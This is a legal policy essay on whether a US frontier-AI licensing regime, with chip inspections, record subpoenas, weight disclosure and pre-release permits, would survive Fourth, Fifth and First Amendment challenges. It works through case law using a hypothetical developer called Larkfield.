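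In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held, five to three, that officials generally need a warrant or something equivalent to inspect the nonpublic parts of a business over the owner's objection, even to enforce a safety rule. The Court reasoned that inspectors would otherwise have almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when.

This kind of warrant is much easier to get than a criminal one. The agency only has to show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and does not need evidence of a violation. An agency that licensed ten developers could plan to visit each one twice a year on dates drawn by lot. A judge could then approve a visit to Larkfield's data center without any sign that Larkfield had miscounted its chips, and without notifying the company first.

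The Supreme Court also said that employees are free to report violations they see at work and that the government may use what they report, so the FRONTIER Act's confidential reporting channel should not raise a search problem.

Officials cannot use an inspection warrant to avoid the stricter rules for criminal searches. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an inspection warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace, according to Inside Privacy. Knowingly lying on an application could mean prison under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, so officials who suspected a Larkfield executive of doing so would need a criminal warrant to search for evidence.

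### Demanding records

Agencies can demand documents more easily than they can enter buildings. Many can issue administrative subpoenas, which are written orders to hand over records, and they need neither a judge's approval nor probable cause to do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can subpoena any records relevant to its investigations of insider trading, as Just Security notes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, objects that agencies can use these subpoenas to collect information first and decide later whether anyone broke the law.

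But the company must have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could go to jail for six months, even if repeated searches had found nothing wrong. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4 because operators could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before being punished for refusing it.

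The procedure *Patel* requires is modest. An officer can fill in a simple subpoena form, and review takes place only if the hotel objects. If the officer suspects that someone will alter the register before the hearing, he can guard it until then. Federal agencies already had about 335 subpoena powers in 2002, so Congress would not have to invent a procedure for AI.

S. 2938 would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because a developer that refused to hand over its code, training data or weights could owe at least $1 million a day, with no hearing before the fines begin. If a developer objected to a request for all its training data and a judge took 60 days to rule against it, the developer could owe at least $60 million. It could probably ask a court to suspend the fines under general administrative law, and that might be enough to uphold the bill, but writing this option into the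 bill would be safer.

Entering a building lawfully also does not entitle officials to read everything they find there. In Barlow's case, the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that inspectors could review, without a warrant, any records directly related to the purpose of their visit. It said that defining the scope of a search is particularly important when documents are involved. A warrant to count Larkfield's chips would not let an official read its engineers' messages.

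If an AI developer rents its chips, officials may seek information from the cloud company instead. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government can probably require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. The government's power to compel access to the customer's data is more doubtful, especially if the customer encrypted the data and kept the keys. Whether a training run produced a model with dangerous capabilities is not an objective figure like a chip count, and a cloud company might have to look through its customer's files to find out.

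Lu also warns that cloud companies may count as government agents if they have no reason of their own to monitor customers' data. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers could count as government agents too, because they would examine developers under a federal license and as federal law requires. If so, a developer could raise a Fourth Amendment objection to a private verifier's demands as well as to an official's.

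### The exception for closely regulated industries

Some businesses have much weaker protection against warrantless inspection. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld the search of a pawnshop whose owner held a federal license to sell sporting guns. A federal agent had asked to see a locked storeroom, and when the owner asked for a warrant, the agent showed him the law that allowed the inspection. The owner unlocked the door, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles that the license did not cover. The Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that officials will inspect his records and stock.

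That sounds like a complete answer for AI licensing, and an agency's lawyers would certainly cite it. But the Court later set conditions. The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard that took cars apart, allows warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business only if all of the following are true:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulations.
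2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further the regulations.
3. The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell the owner that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Before applying these conditions, a court would have to decide whether frontier AI is closely regulated. The industry's newness would not settle the question. New York had regulated junkyards this way only since 1973 and had added the inspections in 1979. The Supreme Court also repeated an earlier observation that it would be absurd to exempt new industries, such as nuclear power, from warrantless inspections merely because their regulation was recent.

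The junkyard rules also resemble the AI proposals. Owners had to register, pay a fee, record every vehicle and part, and open those records to officials. They could lose their licenses for breaking the rules. Open Casebook notes that several federal appeals courts, including the Sixth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits, have applied the pawnshop reasoning to FDA inspections, which many AI proposals use as a model.

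Supreme Court precedent gives reason to doubt that the warrant exception for closely regulated industries would cover frontier AI developers. By 2015 the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. That year it refused to add hotels. Hotels need licenses, but the Court reasoned that every business in Los Angeles needs one and that hotels are not intrinsically dangerous. Rory Little, a law professor, wrote on the day of the ruling that the Court appeared to be narrowing the exception (*An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*).

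In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that requires people who house pet animals to have a license. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a licensee that refuses an inspection can lose the license. The court did not treat the license as decisive and told the lower court to determine whether the business was closely regulated. The relevant factors include any history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, and whether other states have similar ones. The lack of any history of such inspections of AI developers would weigh against treating frontier AI as closely regulated, though the frontier safety laws already in place in three states would weigh in favor.

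Lower courts have applied the exception inconsistently. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* praises a ruling against inspections that gave officers too much discretion, but criticizes courts for repeatedly stretching the exception to industries that are not inherently dangerous. The foundation litigates for property owners, so it has an interest in that reading. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* similarly argues that a trial judge read the exception too broadly.

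An AI licensing requirement alone would probably not overcome constitutional objections to inspection. A detailed statute with standards and a fixed inspection schedule would have a better chance, particularly if the government could show that the covered models help with weapons or escape their developers' control.

Even if the exception to the warrant requirement applied, it might be of little use to an AI agency. Gun inspectors need surprise because a dealer can hide a rifle in minutes, but Larkfield couldn't hide 50,000 chips while an official gets a warrant. It could delete its logs, but officials could prevent that by getting a warrant without notifying the company or by ordering it to preserve them. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in 1992, so state inspectors there would need a warrant anyway.

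#### Evaluators who never leave

Most of these cases concern inspection visits, but the SAFE AI Act's discussion draft would place government evaluators inside a company, and other plans would monitor its chips remotely.

The nearest parallel may be a challenge to a Maine rule that requires lobstermen to carry GPS devices on their private boats, which record their position around the clock. Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026) filed a Supreme Court brief supporting the challenge. The question is whether courts must ask if the government trespassed on private property, and not only whether the owner could reasonably expect privacy. If trespass counts, the argument that licensed businesses should expect less privacy would not be enough to justify a monitoring device on Larkfield's chips or a permanent desk in its office.

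The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin (2023) argues that when the government searches without suspecting anyone in particular, the principles of administrative law should determine whether the search is reasonable. On that view, embedded evaluators would be easier to defend if Congress had clearly authorized them and the agency had written rules for what they may do.

### Trade secrets as property

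Developers depend on secrecy more than most companies do. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas training produces weights mathematically. Patents suit few of the improvements behind AI progress. Trade secret law protects weights, but only while they remain secret.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to submit its test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which later used such data in judging competitors' applications. The law had guaranteed secrecy for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, and the Court held that using those data to judge competitors' applications could be a taking. From 1978, the law told applicants how the agency could use and disclose their data.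 A company that applied on those terms had traded its data for permission to sell, so it had no takings claim, provided the terms rationally served a legitimate government interest.

An AI license could offer the same bargain. Congress could state in advance what Larkfield must disclose and who may see it, and Larkfield could decide whether the license was worth the disclosure.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Patel*, limits that reasoning. To support raisin prices, a federal program required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one season. The government argued that growers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed, saying that selling a crop is not a special benefit the government may withhold until the owner gives up property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous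 products and information related to their hazards.

A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like the pesticides in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* or the raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. Larkfield would argue that training a model was lawful before the license existed, so permission to continue is not a government benefit. The government would answer that the license covers only models powerful enough to be dangerous and requires only the information needed to assess the danger. That answer is much stronger for a law limited to the largest models than for one that covers ordinary software.

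The *Monsanto* argument is also stronger for some materials than for others. Results of tests for help with biological weapons closely resemble pesticide safety data, and security plans resemble it slightly less. Weights are harder to fit into the *Monsanto* bargain because they are the product itself, although pesticide makers also give the EPA their formulas. Training data falls somewhere in between. Officials might need to check whether a model had memorized their test questions, but that would not justify demanding all the data Larkfield had ever collected.

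#### Who sees the secret

Whether compelled disclosure is a taking depends largely on whether the information becomes public. Musser describes two tests for whether a regulation is a taking. A rule that destroys all of a property's economic value is automatically a taking. For other rules, courts weigh the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test applied.

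If Larkfield had to publish its weights, it would lose the secret completely. If it instead gave a copy to testers who kept it confidential and then deleted it, Larkfield could keep selling the same model at the same price. Its remaining loss would be the added risk that someone steals the government's copy, which is real but hard to value. Larkfield's claim would be much stronger if the Energy Department passed the weights to a rival or used them for a purpose unrelated to testing, which S. 2938 does not forbid.

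A lawyer for Larkfield might still cite the raisin case to argue that any compulsory handover is a seizure. But Larkfield would keep its original file, while the growers lost the raisins they handed over. The courts have not settled whether copying a file counts as taking it.

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property if it pays for it. Federal law usually lets an owner sue for compensation, so if the government lost a case, it would probably have to pay the owner but could keep the licensing system. For Larkfield's weights, the compensation could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The Massachusetts law was struck down because it gave the companies no way to seek payment.

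The first important AI case challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming an uncompensated taking. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. Musser, writing in June while xAI's appeal was pending, expects more cases as disclosure rules become more detailed. Small disclosures can matter in AI. For example, an attacker who knows how a company gathers data can plant false material for it to collect.

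Scholars disagree about how far the government can protect itself by warning companies that their disclosures may not stay secret. Musser reports that several specialists in intellectual property think a company has no claim if the law never promised secrecy. Others think the government may not require a company to give up its property rights as a condition of a license. The doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions" sometimes forbids such requirements. The raisin case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, gives the second group a good argument, but it treated hazardous products differently, so the first group's view still stands for a license based on danger.

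### Permits as prior restraint

Duffield called the 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz replied that people should warn others about unconstitutional bills, but that such warnings are useful only from critics with well-calibrated judgment. His complaint about tone was fair, but it did not resolve the legal question.

A prior restraint is a rule that stops someone from speaking without government approval, and courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. When courts allow one, they require safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly and go to court to defend a refusal, and that the court must rule promptly.

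The argument that the First Amendment applies to AI rests on older cases about software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a license. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint, because it gave officials too much discretion and provided too little judicial supervision. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's decision, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

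*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more favorable to the government. A magazine had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the code did when a computer ran it.

The objection applies more strongly to some of the activities the proposals restrict than to others. Training a model on 50,000 chips for 116 days looks like industrial conduct, even if the model can then write. Publishing source code or a research paper is the activity closest to Bernstein's. Publishing weights is harder to classify, because almost nobody reads them for ideas, but researchers study them and other people build on them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

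Selling access to a model raises the question of whether its output is speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, partly because people have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argued the following year that it should not, since nobody is communicating through the output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

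Salib's position is more convincing when applied to a model that hacks into banks than to one that helps a voter write to a newspaper. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024) stresses that people use AI to make art and develop arguments. Banning a model entirely would interfere with those users even if the model itself has no rights.

The main reply is that a license regulates conduct and safety, not opinions. This works well if the agency tests whether a model can copy itself or break into a computer, but badly for the test Altman suggested in 2023, of whether a model can influence people's beliefs. An official who refused a license on that ground would be judging the model's persuasiveness, and it would be hard to keep politics out of the decision. A test for help with biological weapons is easier to defend, but it too concerns information that a model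 gives people. This supports the FRONTIER Act's exclusion of information they could find elsewhere.

In a constitutional challenge, the procedure a law sets may matter as much as the subject it regulates. The June 2026 export controls, which led Anthropic to block two models for every user, came without any public explanation, according to the Cato Institute. Those controls are closer to the official discretion that worried the judges in Bernstein's case than anything in S. 5616. That bill would have required officials to decide within 90 days and explain a refusal.

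#### Being made to speak

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu thinks that requiring companies to report routine data on computing is probably lawful, but that requiring subjective or burdensome reports raises concerns. A rule that Larkfield report how many chips it used would therefore be easier to defend than a rule that it report whether its model erodes civil liberties, one of the harms S. 2938 lists.

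Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to write tools to decrypt its customers' data would be compelled speech, because code is expressive. If courts accepted this argument, developers might use it to challenge an order to build monitoring software or an interface for inspectors. That would be a stretch, because governments routinely make manufacturers install safety equipment, and the DVD case suggests that judges would consider what such software does.

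### Drafting choices that lower the risk

The safest rule for inspecting premises is to require a warrant whenever a developer refuses entry. Congress could tell the agency to publish a neutral inspection plan and let judges issue warrants under it without notice to the developer. The agency could still argue later that the industry had become closely regulated, but its first inspections would not depend on winning that argument.

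When the agency demands records, the statute could give a developer a few days to object before any fine begins. Suppose the agency subpoenas Larkfield's logs on day 58 of training, Larkfield has five days to object, and a judge then has ten days to rule. If Larkfield loses, the agency has the logs by day 73, with 43 days of training left. Larkfield would have to preserve the logs and checkpoints until the ruling. Without a deadline for the judge, a company could use the hearing to delay disclosure until training finished.

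The scope of an inspection should match the danger it addresses. A list of the materials sought, with a reason for each, would answer both the search objection and the objection based on the raisin case. Inspecting a data center need not expose much confidential information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. It also notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, so narrow inspection powers may also be easier to enact.

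Musser points out that a company has less of a claim when the government publishes its information if the law never promised secrecy. But companies will resist giving weights to an agency that doesn't promise secrecy, and a leak would hurt the public too. Congress could promise secrecy for weights, code and training data, limit their use to evaluation, and warn applicants that the government may publish safety results. For any remaining disputes, Congress could copy the pesticide law, under which companies first went to arbitration over the value of their data.

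Answering the speech objection would require limits on the permit itself. The agency could base refusals on listed capabilities, give written reasons and decide by a deadline. After that, the developer could release the model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it, as under Anthropic's draft bill. Congress could require a judge's order to block a release without adopting that bill's high threshold for harm.
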